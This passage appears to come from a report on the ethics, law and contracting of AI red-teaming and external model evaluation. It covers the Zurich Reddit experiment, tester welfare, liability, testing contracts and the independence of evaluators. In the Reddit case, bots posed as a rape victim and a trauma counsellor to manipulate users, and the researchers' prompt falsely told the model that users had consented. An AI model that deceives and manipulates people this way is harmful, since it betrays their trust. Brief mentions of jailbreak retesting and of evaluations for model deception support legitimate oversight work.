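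### The University of Zurich and Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether a language model could change users' minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university said this advice was not legally binding.

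The researchers did not tell the users, and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that their bots posted 1,783 comments over four months. Some bots claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. In an account reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the forum's moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The Decoder also found that the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent, so it need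 not worry about ethics.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public on 26 April. The committee replied that it had been carefully investigated and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The committee could not block publication, and it considered suppression disproportionate because the risks, "e.g. trauma", were minimal. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the committee planned stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

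Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made an important study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method is much safer, but it cannot show whether a person in a live argument changes their mind. The Zurich team therefore had a real scientific reason to want a field experiment, though not a good reason to ignore the committee's advice.

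Nobody established how much harm the study did. When the university mentioned trauma, it was referring to individual users, but Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argued that the study had harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Reviewers who consider each user separately will miss that kind of harm.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

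Some experiments fail if participants know their exact purpose. The Common Rule's exemption for benign interventions allows "authorised deception", in which people agree to join a study after being told that it will mislead them or hide its purpose. A persuasion study could recruit adults on those terms and let them argue with a partner without telling them whether it is a person or a model.

An IRB can also waive consent altogether, but only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, it must also be impracticable to use non-identifiable information instead. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants the relevant facts afterwards. The Reddit study would have had difficulty meeting these conditions, because it is hard to argue that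 a false trauma counsellor advising strangers poses only minimal risk.

Debriefing means telling participants what was false, why the researchers misled them and whom they can contact. In a persuasion study, it should also correct any invented facts, or people may go on believing them. Researchers should let participants withdraw their data if that is still possible. Notifying a forum's moderators is not enough, because a user who argued with a fictional abuse survivor might never see the notice.

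A tester who pretends to be a chemist when talking to a chatbot has not deceived a human participant, but the lie may still raise legal questions. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* warns that many academics assume an IRB has dealt with the law as well as the ethics. Fraud law can apply to deception that an IRB has approved, particularly if the researcher obtains something of value. The paper recommends using no more deception than the study needs, paying the normal price for any service and working in a sandbox where possible.

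### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own consent rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, meaning a temporary trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. High-risk systems include those for hiring people or deciding who gets credit, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 60, the provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out silent approval. The trial can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent. The only exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would prevent the test. Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the system's decisions must be reversible.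 These rules do not replace any ethics review that national or EU law requires.

The final text of the summer's amendments extended Article 60 beyond the Act's list of sensitive uses to products such as medical devices (Council of the European Union, 2026). A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar trials of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, under national frameworks that they must notify to the Commission. The extended rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). Most of the requirements for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

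If the bank in Dublin built a credit-scoring model and tried it on real loan applicants before launch, it would need to follow Article 60. The article would not apply to jailbreaking a test copy of the bank's customer-service chatbot, because that is not a real-world trial and the chatbot is probably not high-risk. Article 60 also does not permit tests of AI practices that the Act bans, even if participants consent.

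### Can ethics boards judge harm to strangers?

One objection to having ethics boards review this work is that their remit is too narrow. Under the Common Rule, IRBs do not consider risks to people who are not research subjects, and they are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board that followed this rule would not consider whether criminals might use a newly discovered jailbreak.

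The other part concerns expertise. IEEE S&P says that an IRB may be completely unfamiliar with problems such as how to disclose a software flaw. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) cites earlier work that identified the same lack of technical knowledge. The Linux case supports this objection, although the researchers made the board's job harder by leaving out details. The Reddit case does not, because the Zurich committee identified the main problems a year before the public did but had no power to enforce its advice.

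Security conferences have added their own ethics checks. After the Linux study, IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if an IRB had approved the study. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Some of the 20 researchers they interviewed feared that too many rules would lead people to have a language model write the section.

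Conference review also comes too late for anyone the study has already harmed. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), from the language technology conference NAACL, makes this point and argues that review should happen when researchers design a study. Hantke and colleagues describe two proposals for earlier review: registering a study's plan in advance, and "federated" review boards that would give researchers specialist advice early.

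Earlier review would probably have stopped the Linux experiment or moved it to a simulated project. Review did not stop the Reddit experiment, which the researchers had registered and submitted to a committee. An institution therefore also needs the power to make conditions binding and a rule that changed designs go back to the reviewers. Zurich's plan to consult communities adds people who understand the harm first-hand. The Minnesota researchers could have asked a senior kernel maintainer to approve the experiment in confidence and block any flawed patch, much as managers approve a fake phishing email without warning their staff. The other maintainers would still not have consented, so the ethics board would have had to decide whether one maintainer's permission was enough.

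## What does an institution owe its testers?

Unlike volunteers in a research study, who can leave whenever they like, employees may not feel free to refuse when their manager tells them to spend a month getting a chatbot to write violent stories. Employers therefore have duties to protect them that do not depend on their consent.

### The duty to prevent psychological harm

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which counts mental impairment as injury, British employers must protect employees' health as far as is reasonably practicable. They owe a similar duty to contractors and anyone else the work may affect. An injured employee can also sue for negligence. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer is liable for psychiatric harm only if it could have foreseen such harm to that particular employee. The court thought an employer that offered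 confidential counselling would rarely be in breach, but in 2007 it held that counselling did not excuse an employer that had failed to reduce an obviously excessive workload.

The European Union's 1989 directive on health and safety requires employers to protect workers "in every aspect related to the work". Employers must assess risks and deal with them at source before relying on individuals to protect themselves. A laboratory that offers therapy but leaves testers reading abuse for eight hours a day has therefore failed to deal with the source first. The directive doesn't name psychological risks, but Germany's statute has named them since 2013.

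American law gives less protection. The general duty in the federal workplace safety statute covers hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm", a description that fits trauma from reading poorly. Workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault and usually bars them from suing the employer for negligence. States differ on whether it covers a mental injury without a physical one. California covers such an injury if work was the main cause, but generally only after six months in the job, which is longer than many tests last.

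Employers can no longer plausibly call psychological harm from disturbing content unforeseeable. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators, employed by outside firms, who said that reviewing violent and sexual posts had traumatised them.

### What studies of red-teamers have found

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on how the work affects people, and the existing studies are small. In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content for a living, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors write. Being good at red-teaming could make people feel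 worse, because each success meant they had made the model produce something harmful.

Participants who spent more hours a week with the material, or more hours without a break, slept worse, though this correlation does not prove that the hours caused the poor sleep. On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Employers helped recruit participants, so the sample may have missed people who had already quit.

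In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that faces prejudice there. They measured participants before and after 45 minutes of trying to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and participants' view of their group's standing fell, but their individual self-esteem did not measurably change. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the researchers had already screened out seven applicants with trauma symptoms. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from the tiring task itself, and the researchers did not measure how long the distress lasted.

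In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) report interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee described managers moving women onto tests of AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. Although this is a single account, reviewers should watch for the practice because assigning unpleasant work by sex is generally unlawful discrimination in the US, the UK and the EU.

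In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming differs from moderation because the tester plays the attacker, and they look to actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators for remedies. They collected no new data, but cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress despite knowing she was not real. The signs were weaker when participants could communicate with her only by text. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

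Evidence from content moderators shows that repeated exposure to harmful content can hurt people, which is enough for an employer to foresee harm to red-teamers. It is a poor guide to how many red-teamers will suffer, because the two jobs differ. Moderators often watch real people being hurt for most of the working day, while the red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content. But red-teamers help create what they see, which may cause guilt that moderators do not feel. The samples are too small to show which difference matters more.

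### Protections a reviewer can require

| Protection | What the test plan should provide | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed assignment | A written description of the material, hours and possible effects before the tester agrees | Workers asked Zhang and colleagues for it. Kim and colleagues used it but did not test it |
| Right to decline or stop | Other work at the same pay, with no need to give a reason | Borrowed from research ethics |
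| Exposure limits | A cap on hours per week and per sitting | The correlation with sleep, which gives no safe number |
| Less vivid material | Blurred faces, muted sound | Workers with longer sessions found blurring more useful |
| Rotation | Regular spells on milder subjects | Analogy with social workers |
| Time with colleagues | Paid time to talk after a difficult session | Correlates with lower distress among moderators |
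| Clinical support | Paid, confidential sessions with someone who knows this work | Among moderators, having it available correlates with lower distress, but using it does not |
| Stepping out of the role | A separate login for attacks and a short routine afterwards | Analogy with actors |

None of these studies compared red-teamers with and without a given protection. Most of the protections are inexpensive, though, so a reviewer can ask for one, such as breaks, without waiting for a controlled trial.

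The weak result for clinical support may mean only that the most distressed people are the most likely to seek help. All nine red-teamers in the 2023 survey had access to professional support, but only five used it. According to Pendse and colleagues, moderators have avoided counsellors because they feared that what they said would reach their employer or traumatise the counsellor. The institution should therefore pay an independent provider, let testers discuss the work with that provider despite any confidentiality agreement, and keep paying for some months after the test ends.

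Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot can be made to racially abuse customers. Staff from the targeted groups may recognise subtle insults that others miss, but they are also the people being insulted. The bank can invite them to take part, but it should not assign them the work because of their ethnicity.

### Contractors and the Scale AI lawsuits

Many of these protections depend on whether the tester is an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing that kind of work. Some professional and business-to-business contracts are exempt. A bank that hires an established security consultant could probably meet all three conditions. A red-teaming firm that pays students by the prompt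 would struggle to meet the second, because testing is its business.

Scale AI pays people to write and rate material for training AI, and treats them as independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued in December 2024, arguing that the workers were employees and that Scale owed them wages. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that the two sides settled for that amount and that a state court gave preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale denies liability, and because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees. A reviewer should check whether the court has given final approval.

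A separate case, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, is closer to red-teaming. According to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, six contractors sued on 17 January 2025 over severe psychological harm from "deeply unsettling" material on Scale's Outlier platform. King & Siegel describe workers who had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. The wage settlement does not resolve the case, which was still pending when lawyers discussed it in the National Law Review in 2025. Its current status needs checking in the court's docket. Contractors can sue for negligence because workers' compensation does not prevent it, but they must prove that the company was at fault, which employees usually do not have to do.

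The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that people who work through a digital platform are employees if the platform directs and controls them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so reviewers need to check each country's version. The institution can avoid much of the uncertainty about a tester's status by giving contractors the same briefing, limits and clinical support as its own staff. If it pays them by the task, it also has to pay for the tasks they decline, because testers who lose income by refusing have little freedom to refuse.

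### Can a tester be personally liable?

Prosecutors can charge a tester who was following an employer's instructions. The employer's authorisation protects the tester if the employer had the right to permit the access, or if the offence requires knowledge the tester lacked. It does not permit the tester to create prohibited material.

In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of Coalfire, a security firm, who had broken into a courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired the firm to test its security, and the two men carried a letter to prove it. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January. Testers of the bank's chatbot should therefore hold copies of the permissions from all four owners, not just a letter from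 their manager.

The law on who pays for a lawyer varies:

- California employers must cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs or obeying instructions, even unlawful instructions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful.
- Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an employee's legal costs but generally compels it to do so only for directors and senior officers who win their cases.
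- British employers must generally reimburse liabilities that an employee incurs by doing the job properly, but not those from an act the employee knew to be illegal.
- German labour courts divide the loss by fault. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and everything for deliberate harm.

A tester outside California should therefore ask for a written indemnity, a promise to cover legal costs and damages. It should require the company to pay bills as they arrive, continue after the tester leaves, and include contractors, whom the Californian rule does not protect. It should also cover a separate lawyer for the tester, because the company's best defence may be that the tester ignored the plan. An indemnity can't keep anyone out of prison, and the law may prevent an employer from reimbursing a criminal fine.

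Testers who exceed the agreed scope can lose their permission and their indemnity. If a bank's chatbot unexpectedly shows a tester one real customer's file, and the tester stops and reports it, there is little sign of criminal intent. A tester who then asks for ten more files knows the access is forbidden. The bank could dismiss that tester and might still have to compensate the customers, since courts often hold employers responsible for wrongs closely connected with the job. The indemnity should exclude only deliberate breaches, because testers would have a reason to hide honest mistakes if it excluded those too.

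### Monitoring the testers

A test log also records employees at work. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Rijo (2026) adds in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook allegedly ran while people worked. Popular AI (2026) reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that Scale replied that it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. No regulator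 had found wrongdoing by early November.

Scale's reply may not be enough under the GDPR, because consent must be freely given and people who need the work can seldom refuse. An institution that relies on legitimate interests instead must show that each kind of monitoring is necessary. Recording prompts, outputs and an agent's actions is easy to justify because the test cannot work without those records, but recording every mouse movement is harder to justify.

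A manager can ask testers how they are, but the AI Act restricts the use of software to detect their distress. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly and does not extend it to detecting burnout.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which must agree before the employer introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A log that links prompts to testers therefore probably needs the council's agreement, even if it identifies testers by number and their names are in another file. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can ask a court to stop an employer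 that goes ahead without its agreement or the board's decision. The council also has a say in how the employer carries out its health and safety duties, so one agreement can cover both the log and the exposure limits. Talks can take months, so the employer should start them well before the test date.

### Reporting concerns despite a confidentiality clause

Testers may discover that their employer is hiding a danger. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, forbids developers of those models to make or enforce a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk. According to the text on FindLaw, current as of 1 January 2026, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and it forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the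 developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes in-house red-teamers who test for weapons knowledge. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Any employee can report a breach of the law, such as a large developer's false statement about how it manages these risks. But SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, even though developers often use them for red-teaming.

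A 2016 federal statute partly fills this gap. It protects employees and contractors from liability under trade secret law when they confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. It does not stop a client from ending the contract.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, volunteers and former staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. No agreement can waive its protections, and people who break a confidentiality clause are not liable if they reasonably believe that their report is necessary to reveal a breach. Whistleblowers must normally use internal or official channels before going public.

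In the UK, a confidentiality clause is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure can be protected even if it concerns a danger to only one person's health. The rule covers employees and many contractors, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A worker loses protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime, so a tester who finds an illegal image should describe it rather than attach it.

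## What should the testing contract settle?

The written authorisation permits the test, while the contract between the client and the outside evaluator covers what the evaluator must deliver, who pays if something goes wrong and who may publish the results. A tester's confidentiality clause usually comes from this contract, which the tester may never see.

### The disputes that each clause prevents

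| Clause | What it should settle | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Subjects, languages, number of attempts, and who judges whether an answer is harmful | The client expected full coverage, but the evaluator sent 5,000 prompts in English |
| Changes | Who can approve a change, and its effect on price and deadline | The evaluator follows a lead for a week and the client won't pay for it |
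| Access | Model version, filters, connected tools, records and staff | The client rejects a finding because the testers did not use the real product |
| Subcontractors | Their names, including any AI service that writes attacks or grades answers | The client's data reaches a company it has never heard of |
| Confidentiality | What is secret, for how long, and the exceptions | The client calls the whole report secret |
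| Ownership | Who may reuse the prompts, tools and results | The client forbids the evaluator to try the same jailbreak elsewhere |
| Liability | Who pays for which kind of harm, up to what limit, and with what insurance | An agent damages a supplier's system and each side blames the other |
| Retesting | Number of attempts, who pays, and what counts as fixed | The client declares a flaw fixed after one failed attack |
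| Termination | Notice, payment for finished work, and rights that continue | The client cancels the test after a bad interim report |

Even experienced organisations can disagree about the scope of testing. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could assess whether its models work against their developers' intentions. In its description of the agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI offered access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data without stating who would choose the models. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards, so the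 limits weren't a complete surprise. If the contract had included a list of models and training runs, both sides would have known how far the terms fell short.

The access clause should cover more than the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that an agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). An evaluator who tests a bank's model without its payment tools could miss the most expensive failures. For developers, the clause should also address when evaluators get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

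### Why penetration-testing wording fails

A typical penetration testing contract requires the evaluator to demonstrate each flaw, the client to fix it, and the evaluator to repeat the attack once. That works for an unpatched server, which normally responds to the same attack in the same way.

Suppose a jailbreak works on a bank's chatbot one time in 20. If the bank changes nothing and the evaluator repeats the attack ten times, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that all ten attempts will fail and the jailbreak will wrongly count as fixed under the contract. The evaluator needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once.

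The retesting clause should therefore set a maximum failure rate and a number of attempts. As with the bank's sample of customer chats, 300 attempts without a success would suggest a rate below about 1 per cent. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for leaked account details, because an attacker with a script can try 10,000 times. The evaluator should also withhold some versions of the attack until the retest. Otherwise the bank could block the exact wording in the report without fixing the weakness.

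A model can also change during the test. Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts on Monday and 30 succeed. The developer updates the model on Wednesday, and 5 of the next 1,000 succeed. The combined success rate of 1.75 per cent is not accurate for either version. The contract should name a dated version and require the client to report any change to the model, the hidden instructions or the filters. If the client cannot prevent an update, the evaluator should repeat a fixed set of attacks on the new version, at the client's expense, and report the two versions separately.

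Developers sometimes give outside assessors several versions of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (saved copies from training) as well as the final candidates for release. The documents under review can also change. When Anthropic was revising a risk report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences.

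If the contract pays for each flaw found, as is common in bug bounties, the evaluator can reword one jailbreak 50 times and claim 50 flaws. A fixed fee avoids disputes over what counts as a separate flaw and removes a reason to exaggerate.

### Matching the developer's and the host's terms

The bank cannot give its evaluator rights that the bank does not have. The solution, which lawyers call "flow-down," is for the bank to copy the restrictions it has accepted from the model developer and the cloud host into its contract with the evaluator, who passes them on to any subcontractor.

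Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its usage policies, service terms, sharing and publication policy, and any other policy OpenAI provides in writing. The evaluator has not signed those terms, but OpenAI can hold the bank responsible if the evaluator breaks them while using the bank's account. If the bank has promised that the evaluator may publish every successful prompt, the bank might have to break one contract to honour the other.

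A reviewer can compare what the three sets of terms allow in attack methods, traffic volume, shared logins, output storage and publication. For example, the evaluator's standard contract may let it keep outputs for two years while the developer requires deletion after 30 days. The bank would then have to negotiate an exception with the developer or make the evaluator delete the outputs sooner. The contract should also cover policy changes during testing. The simplest rule is that the evaluator stops the affected work as soon as the bank notifies it, and the bank pays for the lost time.

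OpenAI applies flow-down to its own subcontractors. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* ban them from handling confidential data through personal email or unapproved services. A subcontractor allowed to keep customer data on its own systems must write a plan covering storage, transfers, retention and deletion. The bank could ask the same of an evaluator and of any AI service the evaluator uses to generate attacks, since prompts to that service may contain customers' words.

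### Liability, indemnities and insurance

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid. If the bank pays an evaluator £60,000 and the test causes a £2 million outage at the payment supplier, a £60,000 cap leaves the bank with most of the loss. The cap does not bind the supplier, which did not sign the contract and can sue either the bank or the evaluator.

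An indemnity decides who finally pays such a claim. Each side should cover the risks it controls. The bank should pay if it listed a server it had no right to offer, and the evaluator should pay if its staff ignored an exclusion. Ordinary wording leaves a gap when an agent goes out of scope without instructions, because the evaluator can argue that it broke no promise. The contract should treat the agent's actions as those of whoever runs it, or divide the cost in stated shares. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic could have settled the question this way for the Claude Mythos 5 test, even though the law on agents remains unclear.

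The law limits how far a contract can exclude or cap liability. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other negligent harm only if the term is reasonable. German law does not let a party exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate harm. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury.

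An indemnity protects the client only to the extent that the organisation giving it can pay. Many evaluators are small non-profits, so the client should ask for professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes in the work, and cyber insurance, which covers intrusions and lost data. Both sides should read the exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have had access to standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Many policies also exclude deliberate acts, which could include the test attacks. Professional policies usually cover a claim only if they are in force when it is made, so the evaluator should keep the cover for several years after the test.

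Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and failed to get internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The contract should put a spending limit on each key, set a deadline in hours for reporting a theft, and state who pays for the unauthorized use.

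### Who owns the attacks, and what is secret?

If the contract doesn't address ownership, a British or American contractor normally keeps the copyright in what it writes and the client has an implied right to use it, which leaves both sides unsure of their rights. The evaluator should keep the tools and prompts it brought, and the client needs a permanent right to use the report and every successful attack to repair its systems. The client should not train its model on the evaluator's private test questions without permission, because a model trained on them can pass the test without being any safer.

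The evaluator also needs permission to warn other developers. A jailbreak that works on the bank's chatbot may work on other models, and a contract that gives the bank exclusive ownership of the findings could stop the evaluator from telling anyone.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One contract lets the assessor use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. An assessor under that contract could find a serious flaw and be unable to publish it or say which clause prevented publication.

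The definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots" that are not public on the planned publication date. Findings about a model can therefore become publishable once it is released, but many training checkpoints never are. Under another, more permissive excerpt, secrecy generally ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial results from public versions. OpenAI called these excerpts illustrative, so an institution should negotiate from its own draft instead of assuming they are standard.

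### How independent is the evaluator?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators can fully meet that standard, because the developer controls the model they need to examine.

Payment is the most obvious problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator that wants another contract next year still has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government. Neither exists yet, so it pays the consultancy Accenture directly, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.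 EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators, including their funding, by 15 December 2026.

Unpaid evaluators often receive other benefits. METR took no money for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). This benefit is small compared with a consultancy fee, and readers can judge it because METR disclosed it.

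Other ties between assessors and developers are harder to measure. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

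METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In October, according to 春夏冬, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access is stronger, because even an evaluator with integrity can't do its work without access.

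A contract can address some threats to the evaluator's independence. It should make the evaluator disclose shares, job offers and takeover talks, and bar its staff from joining the client for a fixed period. It should also set the fee in advance and require the client to give notice and reasons before withdrawing access. The client will want to vet the people who enter its offices, but it should be able to reject them only on grounds listed in the contract, because otherwise it could quietly exclude its critics.

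### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", after a similar pledge from Anthropic. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Each OpenAI assessor has its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest description.

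| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team, except to customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Transluce has a handful of models and selected evaluations for six weeks. Apollo has six people there for four months, within a set scope |
| Redaction | Agreed categories only, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential or non-public information. Apollo's terms rule out cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable |
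| Delay | No right to delay among the terms that 春夏冬 describes | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Veto | None | None over a whole report, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | In talks about non-profits using their own funds for some of the work | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks |

Anthropic's terms give METR clearly broader access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The difference on redaction is smaller than it looks, because a list of categories restrains a developer less when the developer also interprets it.

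OpenAI's terms include some useful checks. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Apollo may use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

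Readers have already had to rely on that right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which was much broader than the October categories, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, could state that the developers had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

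### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious users, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. It withholds model architecture because evaluators also work for rivals and could leak it by accident. It thinks architecture is rarely relevant to a risk assessment, and it can approve exceptions. It also keeps the six METR staff separate from METR's other work. It justified the November redactions by saying that the evidence could accelerate other AI developers.

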